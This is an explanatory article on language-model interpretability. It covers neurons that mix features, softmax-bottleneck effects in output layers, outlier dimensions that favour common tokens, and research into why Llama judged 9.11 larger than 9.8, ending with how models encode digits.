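The post suggests that such a neuron could also be harmless if its two features never occur in the same context, because the network can use the context to tell them apart. A neuron might be active for dogs in parks and aeroplanes at airports, for example, while other neurons represent the setting. The final layer could then output "dog" only when both the shared neuron and the park neuron are active. This could work with positive activations alone, but the counts of polysemantic neurons above come from pairs with opposite signs.

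### Evidence from other networks

A year before the post, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found networks that performed equally well but mixed features to very different degrees. Each input contained about eight of 512 possible features. A fixed random table compressed the feature values into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 neurons had to recover all 512 values. The team then presented each feature alone and called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

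The learning rate sets how much training changes the weights at each step. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but those with higher rates had many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic ones. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

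The starting values also mattered. Before training, Jermyn and colleagues subtracted 1 from the constant that each neuron adds to its weighted inputs, so that no neuron was active at first. A small amount of weight decay then brought the constants back towards zero until the neurons began to respond. With this change, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. They weakly favoured the explanation that monosemantic networks and networks with mixed neurons were separate solutions, with no path between them along which the loss stayed the same.

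These experiments partly answer the objection about co-occurrence, because neurons still mixed features even though several features were usually present at once and there were twice as many neurons as features. But they don't test the chance-collision mechanism, because compressing the features into 64 numbers causes interference before the signal reaches the neurons, which leaves the network more interference to handle than the autoencoder had. The mixed neurons also mostly responded to most of the features, whereas a chance collision joins only two.

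Some of that mixing was also useful. Even the most monosemantic networks had about 64 highly mixed neurons, which together computed a linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its output. But mixing can also hurt performance. When the task was to recover absolute values instead, networks with more monosemantic neurons had a lower loss.

A network with one neuron per feature does not need superposition, but two features can still share a neuron by chance. These collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. For 10,000 features, that would be 100 million neurons.

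*Incidental polysemanticity* instead proposes copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. Ideally, each copy would then keep one feature. In the autoencoder, this should work about half the time, because each feature would settle on one of the two copies at random. One could repeat the procedure for features that still share a neuron.

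*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that a related approach, adding neurons without adding weights, reduces entanglement between the parts of true-or-false rules. The paper measures entanglement partly by feature capacity, as defined by Scherlis and colleagues. Feature capacity shows how much features overlap, but not whether a shortage of neurons or the starting weights caused the overlap.

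The same difficulty arises in large networks, where nobody has a complete list of the features. Shi and colleagues point out that to show a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, researchers have to recover that many features from its activations.

In a language model, a count of chance collisions would also have to exclude neurons that merely detect a word with several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* notes that earlier work on the origins of polysemanticity, including Lecomte et al., did not check for this. The autoencoder avoids the problem because its features are separate by construction.

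The 2023 post leaves open whether most of the mixing in real networks is necessary or incidental, and whether researchers could tell which from the finished weights alone. Large models probably represent more features than they have neurons, in which case n²/4m no longer applies. The starting weights could still influence which features share a neuron, so comparing networks trained from different seeds may reveal more than examining one finished network.

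## How does a language model's output layer tie unrelated words and numbers together?

A language model's output layer has to score every token in a known vocabulary, so here researchers have a complete list of what the layer must represent. The layer also has far fewer dimensions than tokens, so it is a good place to work out exactly how a shortage of dimensions connects unrelated words and numbers.

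### How the output layer scores tokens

After its last layer, the model has a final activation vector, h. The output layer stores a vector uₜ of the same length for each token t. The token's logit, its score before the model computes probabilities, is the dot product of the two:

zₜ = h·uₜ

A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / the sum, over every token s, of exp(zₛ)

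Here exp(z) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power z. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them, but raising one logit by 1 relative to another multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used these formulas for an older type of network, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still gives them as the standard design.

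Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) list the sizes of eight models in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. Llama-3-8B scores 128,256 tokens from a vector with 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 tokens per dimension. Mistral-7B has 8 tokens per dimension and Gemma-2-9B has 71. Gemma also uses the same vector to represent a token in the input and to score it in the output, so any overlap between two tokens' vectors affects both. Llama and Mistral learn separate input and output vectors.

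### What happens to other tokens when one logit rises

Suppose the final activation changes by some vector Δ, perhaps because the prompt contains a different word or because a researcher has edited the activation. Every logit then shifts by

δₜ = Δ·uₜ

and the new probability of token t is

pₜ exp(δₜ) / the sum, over every token s, of pₛ exp(δₛ)

where the p's are the old probabilities. A token therefore becomes more likely only if

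δₜ > log Σ pₛ exp(δₛ)

The right-hand side is a kind of average of all the shifts, with more weight on tokens that were already likely and extra weight on large positive shifts. A token's probability can therefore fall even when its logit rises by more than the ordinary average.

In an invented example with three tokens and two dimensions, the output vectors are (1, 0) for "piano", (0.6, 0.8) for "47" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "gravel". At the activation (0, 0), every logit is 0 and each token has a probability of one third. Moving the activation to (2, 0), along the vector for "piano", shifts the logits by 2, 1.2 and −1.2. The exponentials of these shifts sum to 11.01, so a token's probability rises only if its logit shifts by more than log(11.01/3), or about 1.30. The probability of "piano" rises to 0.67, while "47" is just below the threshold and falls to 0.30. "Gravel" falls to 0.03.

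"47" has lost probability, but "gravel" has lost much more. The two started out equally likely, and "47" is now about 11 times as likely as "gravel", because its logit is 2.4 higher and exp(2.4) is about 11. Nothing about pianos makes "47" a better continuation than "gravel". Half of the difference in logits comes from the overlap of 0.6 between the vectors for "piano" and "47", and the other half comes from the overlap of −0.6 between the vectors for "piano" and "gravel".

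The size of the change matters too:

| Activation | "piano" | "47" | "gravel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0) | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| (2, 0) | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| (4, 0) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

A small step towards "piano" makes "47" more likely, but a large step makes it less likely. Two researchers who tried different step sizes could therefore disagree about whether the direction promotes or suppresses "47", even though the output vectors were the same in both experiments. They would agree if they compared logits, or the ratio of the probability of "47" to that of "gravel".

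The network can predict "piano" without favouring "47", despite the overlap. If the activation moves to (0, −2) instead, the logit for "piano" stays at 0 and the other two both fall to −1.6. "Piano" then has a probability of 0.71, and "47" and "gravel" have 0.14 each. This direction is at right angles to the vector for "piano", but it separates "piano" from the others more evenly than the vector itself does. A trained network can learn to use such directions, so we can use a large overlap between two output vectors to predict what happens if somebody pushes the activation along one of them, but not necessarily what the network does in ordinary use.

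### The softmax bottleneck

With three tokens, two dimensions are enough to produce any set of nonzero probabilities, because two ratios between the probabilities determine all three. Each further token adds a ratio, and once there are more ratios than dimensions, the network can't set them all independently.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives a simple example of such a restriction. The vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" tend to form a parallelogram, so that king − man = queen − woman. If the parallelogram is exact, the logits for "king" and "woman" have the same total as those for "queen" and "man" in every context. It follows that

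p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

If a sentence should continue with "king" or "woman" with equal probability, and almost never with "queen" or "man", the model can't represent those probabilities. When "king" and "woman" are equally probable, the equation requires "queen" and "man" together to have at least as much probability as "king" and "woman" together, so "king" and "woman" can each have a probability of at most 0.25. These four words are related, but the algebra is the same for any four tokens whose vectors form a parallelogram.

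For most tokens the restriction is much looser. In a layer with m dimensions, the log probabilities of any m + 2 tokens satisfy at least one fixed equation of this kind. For Llama-3-8B, this applies to any 4,098 tokens, and the whole vocabulary has to satisfy at least 124,159 independent equations. However, an equation with thousands of terms barely restricts any two of them. The shortage of dimensions therefore ties tokens together collectively, without guaranteeing a strong tie between any particular word and number.

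Yang and colleagues called this limit the softmax bottleneck and described it in terms of rank. In a table of logits with a row for each context and a column for each token, each row is a weighted sum of m fixed patterns, one for each dimension of the layer. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns needed to build all its rows this way, so the rank of the logits is at most m. To get log probabilities, the softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a row. This adds at most one more pattern, so *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives the limit as m + 1. If the table of a language's true log probabilities has a higher rank, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

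Whether real language needs a higher rank is an open question. Yang and colleagues suspected that it does, because the next word depends so much on context. "Korea" often follows "north" in an article about international politics, but seldom in a textbook on American domestic history. They acknowledged that this would be hard to prove, since nobody knows the true probabilities.

They tested the idea indirectly with a network that computed several softmax distributions and averaged them. Because the averaging comes after the exponentials, the result can have a much higher rank. On a standard text collection with a vocabulary of 10,000, an ordinary model with 400 output dimensions produced a table of rank 400. The averaging model had only 280 dimensions but reached a rank of 9,981. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 55.97, lower than the ordinary model's 58.95.

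A control model mixed the activations before a single softmax, which adds similar components without raising the rank above 280. Its perplexity was 57.55, so nearly half of the improvement on this collection didn't require a higher rank. But on a second collection, the control was slightly worse than the ordinary model, and the averaging model was still clearly better. The higher rank therefore probably helped these networks, which were small by current standards.

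*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) is less favourable to the hypothesis. It tests how closely a table of logits with a rank of 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, can match a sample of observed next-token distributions. The match was far closer than even the largest trained models in the study achieved, so most of their error on that sample came from something other than the bottleneck. The paper leaves open whether this holds for larger samples. This is an important reservation because a table with only 2,560 contexts can't have a rank above 2,560, whatever the language is like.

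The bottleneck also matters less if the model only has to choose the most likely token. *Lost in Backpropagation* points out that the limit on rank doesn't restrict which token can come first. Two dimensions would be enough if all the output vectors lay on a circle, because an activation pointing at any one of them would give that token the highest logit. Trained vectors may not be arranged this way, though. If one token's vector is the average of several others, its logit is always the average of theirs, so it can never be higher than all of them.

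*Lost in Backpropagation* instead treats the bottleneck mainly as a problem for training. Once the correct next token is known, the ideal correction is a list with one entry per token. The correct token's logit should rise in proportion to 1 − p, and every other token's should fall in proportion to its own p. Instead of this list, the earlier layers receive the sum of the output vectors weighted by its entries, which has only m numbers.

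In the three-token example, suppose the activation is (0, 0) and "piano" is correct. The ideal correction to the logits is 0.67 for "piano" and −0.33 for each of the others. The sum of the output vectors, weighted by these corrections, is (0.67, −0.53). If the activation moves by this amount, the logits shift by 0.67 for "piano", −0.03 for "47" and −0.83 for "gravel". Nearly all of the reduction falls on "gravel", although the ideal correction would lower "47" and "gravel" equally. Further training can correct this, and the output vectors themselves also change during training. Still, training on one token changes the scores of others according to their vectors, whether or not their meanings are related.

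### How much do real output vectors overlap?

Most pairs of tokens in a real model overlap far less than the 0.6 in the example. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlap in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They rescaled every output vector to length one and took the dot product of every pair. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m for a layer with m dimensions, which would give a typical overlap of about 0.016 when m is 4,096. The measurements were noisy, and the team did not fit a line to them.

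This is close to the minimum set by the general bound on interference, but it doesn't show that training has arranged the vectors carefully, because vectors pointing in random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. And since the measurement is an average over all pairs, a few pairs could still overlap heavily.

To estimate how much accidental overlap matters, suppose all the output vectors have the same length and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and the activation moves along one token's vector until its logit has risen by 10. Another token's logit typically shifts by about 0.16, up or down, which changes its probability relative to an unaffected token by a factor of about 1.2. But some overlaps are likely to be larger in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The token with the largest positive overlap should gain about 0.7, which roughly doubles its probability relative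 to an unaffected one. So each token should have a few accidental partners even when nothing in the training data connects them. This would hardly show in ordinary text, because doubling a probability of one in a million only raises it to two in a million.

Real output vectors aren't random, and some of their overlap has a sensible cause. Liu and colleagues observe that both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like". The model needs an activation that makes both likely, which tends to pull their vectors together. Number tokens also have their own structure. The largest overlaps in a trained model therefore may not be accidents.

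Overlap may also depend on how common a token is. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce artificial features, some of which occurred much more often than others. When the networks represented all the features, the common ones had longer vectors and small overlaps, while the rare ones overlapped more. If language models do the same, rare tokens should overlap by accident with more tokens than common ones do. However, the team also suggests that language models may have enough dimensions to avoid this crowding. The most regular arrangements of nearly perpendicular vectors can hold at most about m²/2 vectors in m dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, this is about 8.4 million, or 65 times the size of Llama's vocabulary.

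If small overlaps are a main source of error, the error should fall in proportion to 1/m as model width m increases. After allowing for a part of the error that doesn't depend on model size, Liu and colleagues estimated that the rest fell as m to the power −0.91, which is close to 1/m. This supports their account, but wider models usually also have more layers, which should improve predictions for other reasons. They could not separate the two effects with these models.

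### Dimensions that favour common words

Tokens can also become connected through a small number of dimensions with extreme values. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues found that a few such dimensions, now known as outlier dimensions, had a large effect on language models. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, confirmed this for BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that fill in missing words. The standard version of BERT has 110 million parameters, and they set just 48 of them, all in two dimensions, to zero. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing two random dimensions made no difference.

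The values in these two dimensions were related to how common a token was in the training text. The relation was much stronger than for random dimensions, although it varied from layer to layer. Unrelated words of similar frequency therefore tended to have similar values in these dimensions. Disabling the two dimensions also made BERT predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often.

To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller versions of BERT from the same starting weights. For one version, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens in the training text with random rare ones. Removing the most damaging dimension reduced this version's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for the version trained on normal sentences. This suggests that frequency is a cause, but the altered text also made the model worse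 overall, and the researchers note that a weaker model might depend less on its outliers for that reason alone.

Macocco and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of newer models, where these dimensions directly affect the logits. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and had them predict the next token. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions out of several thousand.

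In five of the eight models, these outlier dimensions helped to predict common tokens. Pythia-12B, for instance, has 36 of them. Setting them to zero reduced its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 random dimensions to zero had almost no effect on accuracy. When the researchers kept only the 36 outliers and set the other 5,084 dimensions to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was still right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept only 36 random dimensions.

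A logit is a sum of products, one for each dimension, so we can calculate the outliers' contribution separately. In Pythia-12B, they add about 5 to the logit for "the". On its own, this makes "the" about 150 times as likely relative to a token that gets no contribution from them. The outliers add about the same amount to the logit for "the" when the model correctly predicts "States", but the other dimensions add more to the logit for "States".

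The outliers therefore act like a constant that the rest of the layer corrects when necessary. Favouring common words by default is reasonable, because "the" and "a" alone account for 7.5% of the correct answers in the test. Pythia also predicted common words too often early in training, at step 500, when it had only one outlier dimension, and by step 4,000 it had 38. The network seems to have learned this strategy in some other form before it used the outliers for it.

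Outlier dimensions also tie together unrelated tokens. With only its 12 outlier dimensions left, Llama-3-8B most often predicted "in", a comma, an opening bracket and "and". This mixture has a function, because a model should favour common tokens when it has little information about the context. But a researcher who pushed the activation along one of these dimensions might see only a strange mixture of words and punctuation, and conclude that the dimension was an accident of training.

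This explanation doesn't cover every outlier. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions nearly cancel, and removing them reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In StableLM-12B, removing the outliers reduced accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, but the outliers didn't favour any identifiable set of common tokens. Removing BERT's outliers made it predict common tokens more often, which is the opposite of what this explanation would lead us to expect. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model and from how the two teams defined an outlier. The 2022 study also examined dimensions that are extreme throughout the network, whereas most of the last-layer outliers in the newer models are not extreme in earlier layers.

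## Why did Bible neurons affect whether a model thought 9.8 or 9.11 was larger?

Each vector in the output layer belongs to a known token, but neurons in earlier layers have no labels. To find out whether one of these neurons affects an answer, researchers have to guess what it responds to, change its activation and see whether the answer changes.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, often called 9.11 larger than 9.8. In *Monitor*, published in October 2024, Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce looked for active neurons that might explain the mistake, and found groups whose descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. The numbers might activate these neurons because Americans write 11 September as 9/11, gravity accelerates falling objects by about 9.8 metres per second every second, and the Gospel of Matthew has a verse 9:11. These associations don't help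 to decide which decimal is larger.

Transluce produced the descriptions with an automated system, which it had used to describe all 458,752 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. A "Bible neuron" is therefore a neuron that this system described as responding to Bible verses, and it may respond to other things as well. The system's descriptions scored 0.61 on average on Transluce's automated quality measure, compared with 0.55 for human-written ones.

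### What happened without the Bible neurons

The team tested the model on 1,280 comparisons, first normally and then with 500 neurons set to zero, a method called ablation.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible neurons | 76% |
| Combined set | 79% in the table, 77% in the text |

If we treat the comparisons as independent, chance would typically move a score of 55% by about 1.4 percentage points, so removing random neurons had no clear effect. Removing the 500 Bible neurons, only about one in every 900, raised accuracy by 21 points and eliminated nearly half of the mistakes.

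Transluce's write-up gives two different figures for the combined set, so switching off the additional neurons improved accuracy by either 3 points or 1. Either way, switching off the Bible neurons alone produced most of the improvement. But the model still got nearly a quarter of the comparisons wrong without them, so they can't be the only cause of the mistakes.

The team gave three reasons for caution. The neurons might interfere with the model's answers in some general way unrelated to the Bible. They might also be polysemantic, in which case the mistakes could come from something they respond to that their descriptions leave out. Finally, the result might be overfitted to a small set of examples, so removing the same neurons would help less with other comparisons.

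The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out general distraction. Most neurons are only weakly active on any one input, so setting 500 random ones to zero may change very little. A stricter test would remove 500 neurons that are as active as the Bible neurons on these questions but have unrelated descriptions. If accuracy rose just as much, the connection with the Bible would probably be irrelevant.

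### Is 9.11 a decimal or a verse?

The Bible neurons may lead the model to treat 9.11 as a verse instead of a decimal. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, points out that verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and that version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. In both systems, as in dates with the month first, the numbers before and after the mark are separate counters. A model that treated 9.11 as a verse would therefore put it after 9.8 and wrongly answer that 9.11 is the larger decimal.

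On this account, the association is partly meaningful, because the training text contains many numbers of this form that follow verse order, and a model has to learn that order to place verses correctly. The same neurons also affect a question about decimals, and that part is accidental. The account predicts that neurons for gravity matter less than those for verses or dates, because gravity doesn't imply any order between 9.8 and 9.11.

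Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to represent both Bible verses and software version numbers. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues units inside language models, covers a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 11 of this model. The automated description of one of the autoencoder's learned units, or latents, mentions Bible references such as "1:16". The description of another mentions software version numbers, but a second automated description calls the same latent simply "numbers", so a latent's label can depend on which system wrote it. We can't tell from these descriptions whether either latent is active for 9.11 or affects comparisons.

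A comment on the LessWrong post *Introducing Transluce* describes a similar case. When the commenter asked how many "rs" are in "berry", Llama answered zero. The commenter found active neurons connected with currency and Indian cities, suppressed them and got the correct answer, two. "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, so here too the string in the question has a second meaning. But this was one question with no control, and suppressing other neurons might also have changed the answer.

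A more direct test would be to set the Bible neurons to zero and ask the model which of two verses comes later. If the neurons represent verse order, the model should get worse at comparing verses and better at comparing decimals. If only its answers about decimals change, "Bible verses" probably doesn't describe what the neurons contribute to the comparison.

### Do the tokens explain the mistake?

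A more common explanation is the way models split numbers into tokens. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) attributes the mistake largely to this, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) describes how it could happen. A model may receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". If it compares the last tokens as whole numbers, it will choose 9.11, because 11 is larger than 9.

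Llama's tokens fit this explanation. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models give each number of up to three digits its own token, whereas Qwen models use a separate token for each digit. If the mistake requires a token for "11", Qwen models should not make it.

But *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B makes the same mistake, writing that 11 is greater than 8 and therefore .11 is greater than .8. This is one answer, and a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. Still, it shows that a model can treat the digits after the point as eleven without having a token for eleven.

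Other evidence about tokens is less useful here. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found similar patterns in Qwen3, which mostly splits numbers into single digits, and Olmo3, which mostly splits them into groups of three. But every decimal in that study had three digits after the point, so a model that read those digits as a whole number would still get the order right, and the study couldn't detect the mistake.

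Ni found that Claude Opus 4.6 remained at least 90% accurate on much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did, and attributed such differences to the models' tokenisers. But the models also differ in training and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokenisers.

Transluce's experiment is stronger evidence that the tokens aren't the whole explanation, because accuracy rose from 55% to 76% with the tokens unchanged. But the two explanations are compatible, since a token for "11" may make it easy to read the digits as a whole number, while neurons in later layers affect whether the model uses that reading to answer.

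### Does the mistake depend on the prompt?

Sandoval (2025) reports in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the mistake only in some prompt formats. It answered wrongly when the question had "Q:" before it and "A:" after it, but correctly when the question had only "Answer:" after it. Both prompts contained the same two numbers, so a difference in how the model splits them into tokens is unlikely to explain the result.

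Sandoval looked for the cause in attention, the part of each layer that moves information between token positions. In this model, each layer's attention has 32 parallel units called heads. The neurons Transluce studied are in the other part of the layer, the MLP.

In the main experiment, Sandoval recorded the output of the attention heads in layer 10 for the successful prompt and inserted it into a run with the failing prompt. This corrected the answer, but the same procedure in layers 9 and 11 did not. Transferring attention patterns from the failing prompt to the successful one caused the mistake. The heads also gave more weight to formatting tokens in the failing prompt (75.6%, compared with 59.4%), but changing that share directly made no difference.

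Sandoval's and Transluce's results could both be right. Attention in layer 10 could pass on information about the format, which could then affect how strongly later neurons respond to 9.11 as a Bible verse. If so, replacing the attention output should make those neurons less active, and removing the neurons should have little effect on a prompt the model already answers correctly.

Sandoval tested eight neurons, chosen because they were more active with the failing format, regardless of their descriptions. Moving their activations towards the values from the successful prompt never corrected the answer. This is weak evidence against Transluce's result, because most of the eight had nearly the same activation in both formats, so the intervention hardly changed them. It also involved far fewer than 500 neurons.

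Several details make Sandoval's own results uncertain. In the 1,000 repetitions behind the main claims, the model was given the same prompt and always picked the most likely next token, so the repetitions should all give the same answer and provide little more evidence than one run. For other models, the paper gives error rates such as 85% and 5% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. The appendix also gives the "Q:" and "A:" format as an example of the successful prompt.

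The paper's most surprising claim is that any eight of layer 10's 16 even-numbered heads can correct the answer, while seven never can and odd-numbered heads don't help at all. A head's number is only a label, so it isn't obvious why training would divide the work this way. The paper is also inconsistent about which heads are needed. The introduction at one point describes all 32 as necessary, but according to a figure caption, each even-numbered head can correct the answer alone.

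The method section describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take about 6.6 million runs, which is hard to reconcile with the reported total computing time of four to five hours. The claim about even and odd heads therefore needs independent replication.

Sandoval also tried five pairs of numbers in the failing format:

| Pair | Larger decimal | Later verse | Model's answer |
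|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | Correct |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | Correct |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | Correct |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | Wrong |

In every pair, the larger decimal is the earlier verse. If the model always compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, it would have made five mistakes, but it made two. The correct answer for 8.7 and 8.12 is particularly hard to explain, because this pair has the same form as 9.8 and 9.11. Both mistakes involve .11, so associations with specific numbers may matter, but five pairs are too few to tell.

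Replacing the attention output corrected the answer for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval suggests that the model splits two-digit numbers differently, but this can't be the reason if newer Llama models have one token for every number of up to three digits, because 10 would then be a single token just like 9.

### Could the model just prefer one answer?

Models can also get comparisons wrong because they favour a particular answer regardless of the numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. The second number is the wrong answer to "9.8 or 9.11?", so a model with this preference would appear to misunderstand decimals. Swapping the numbers would test for this.

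*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a small study that took its author about 15 hours, found a strong preference for "Yes" in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a model from Google. The prompts asked whether one number was greater than another, and the model could answer only "Yes" or "No":

| Decimals | Correct when the answer is "Yes" | Correct when the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Different lengths | 100% | 15% |
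| Same length | 100% | 5% |

For decimals of different lengths, this gives an overall accuracy of about 58%, close to the 55% that Transluce found for Llama. But Gemma did even worse on decimals of the same length, such as 9.12 and 9.34. Reading these as verses or comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers would give the correct order, so most of Gemma's mistakes must have another cause.

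The correct answer was available inside Gemma before the last layer. Answers taken directly from the activations of the layers just before it reached 80–90% accuracy. The last layer's MLP then pushed the result towards "Yes". Setting about 50 of its 9,216 neurons to zero improved accuracy, including on questions not used to choose the neurons.

Removing neurons can improve accuracy by weakening a preference for one answer, in which case the improvement isn't evidence about the concepts in the neurons' descriptions. To check for this in Llama, researchers could separate the pairs of numbers that have the same order as decimals and as Bible verses from the pairs that don't. If the Bible neurons cause mistakes by introducing the verse order, removing them should help mainly when the two orders differ. If they cause a general preference, the effect should depend more on which number appears first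 in the question or on how the question is worded.

Yuchi and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 55% of the mixed-notation questions correctly, although a probe could read the correct answer from its activations 95% of the time. So Llama, like Gemma, can represent a comparison correctly and still give the wrong answer.

Yet they report 100% accuracy when both numbers used the same notation, which seems to contradict Transluce's 55%. The difference probably comes from the choice of numbers. Their examples in ordinary notation are whole numbers, such as 560 and 580, whose order doesn't depend on how they are read. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) also found that Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, was 92–97% accurate on pairs of whole numbers that differed in only one digit.

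### Do current models still make the mistake?

*Number Cookbook* (2024), a benchmark of basic number skills, cited 9.11 > 9.9 as an example of a surprising error in otherwise capable models. By July 2025, every model in a small test by Liang correctly answered that 9.9 is larger. But when Liang asked which *version* was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation treated the version numbers as decimals. We would expect these results if the decimal and version readings compete and newer models have come to favour decimals, but the test had too few questions to establish this.

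Similar mistakes continued in some versions of GPT-5. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* reported that the chat model failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, whose answer is 0.79. One said that even the smallest GPT-5 reasoning model got it right nearly every time. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar test with 10.9 = x + 10.11, in which GPT-5's answer depended on the mode selected in Microsoft 365.

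Ni's August 2026 survey still describes the 9.11 mistake as frequent in leading models, but its tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 don't include an error rate for that question. The tests do show that the models become less reliable as numbers get longer. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3's accuracy across all the *Number Cookbook* tasks rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on inputs longer than the benchmark's normal range, but fell from 92.5% to 86.4% on inputs within that range.

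## How are numbers represented, and what do they get mixed with?

Much of the way language models represent numbers is systematic, even though a model may put 9.11 above 9.8. Models from different companies also develop similar representations. But the same activations also reflect how a number is spelled and what other quantities belong to the same person or place.

### Digits on a circle

The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. If a language model added numbers as slightly noisy sizes, it would make mistakes such as 831 or 834. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva point out that models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, which are further from 833 but still have only one wrong digit. When they gave Llama 3 8B sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its mistakes were in a single digit, often not the last one. Yet Llama reads 375 as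 a single token, which doesn't show that the number contains a 7, so the model has to learn this from how people use the number.

Levy and Geva suspected that the model represents each digit separately, with the ten digits spaced evenly around a circle. Digit k is at an angle of 2πk/10, or 36k degrees, which is the point

(cos(2πk/10), sin(2πk/10))

A three-digit number needs three circles. For 375, the angles are 108, 252 and 180 degrees.

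For each circle, they trained a probe with two directions. The dot products of the activation vector with these directions are the coordinates of a point, whose angle gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit.

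Probes for most other bases got no more than about 20% right, and a probe using a single circle with 2,000 positions identified fewer than 1% of the numbers. The activations may still contain information about overall size, because neighbouring positions on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart and a tiny error gives the wrong number. A base-10 probe can be wrong by almost 18 degrees and still find the right digit.

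To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation along one circle's two directions in layer 3. This moves the digit halfway round the circle, so the 7 in 375 becomes a 2 and the answer should be 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would be correct only 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model may also represent the number in other ways or pass on some information before layer 3.

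Separate digits resist noise. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a scale of sizes, but is too small to turn one digit into another. However, arranging the digits on a circle makes 9 and 0 neighbours. This suits counting, because 20 comes after 19, but 9 and 0 differ more in size than any other two digits.

### Do different models use the same code?

As numbers increase, each coordinate on the circle that represents the last digit rises and falls in a wave that repeats every 10. Researchers therefore also call number embeddings sinusoidal, meaning that they consist largely of such waves. A Fourier transform measures the strength of the wave at each period.

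*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Similarities between number embeddings were more consistent across models than similarities between the embeddings of other tokens, although some Phi models matched the rest less well. The 63 strongest waves in the number embeddings were also the same in all eight models, but the team did not find the same agreement for other tokens. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement.

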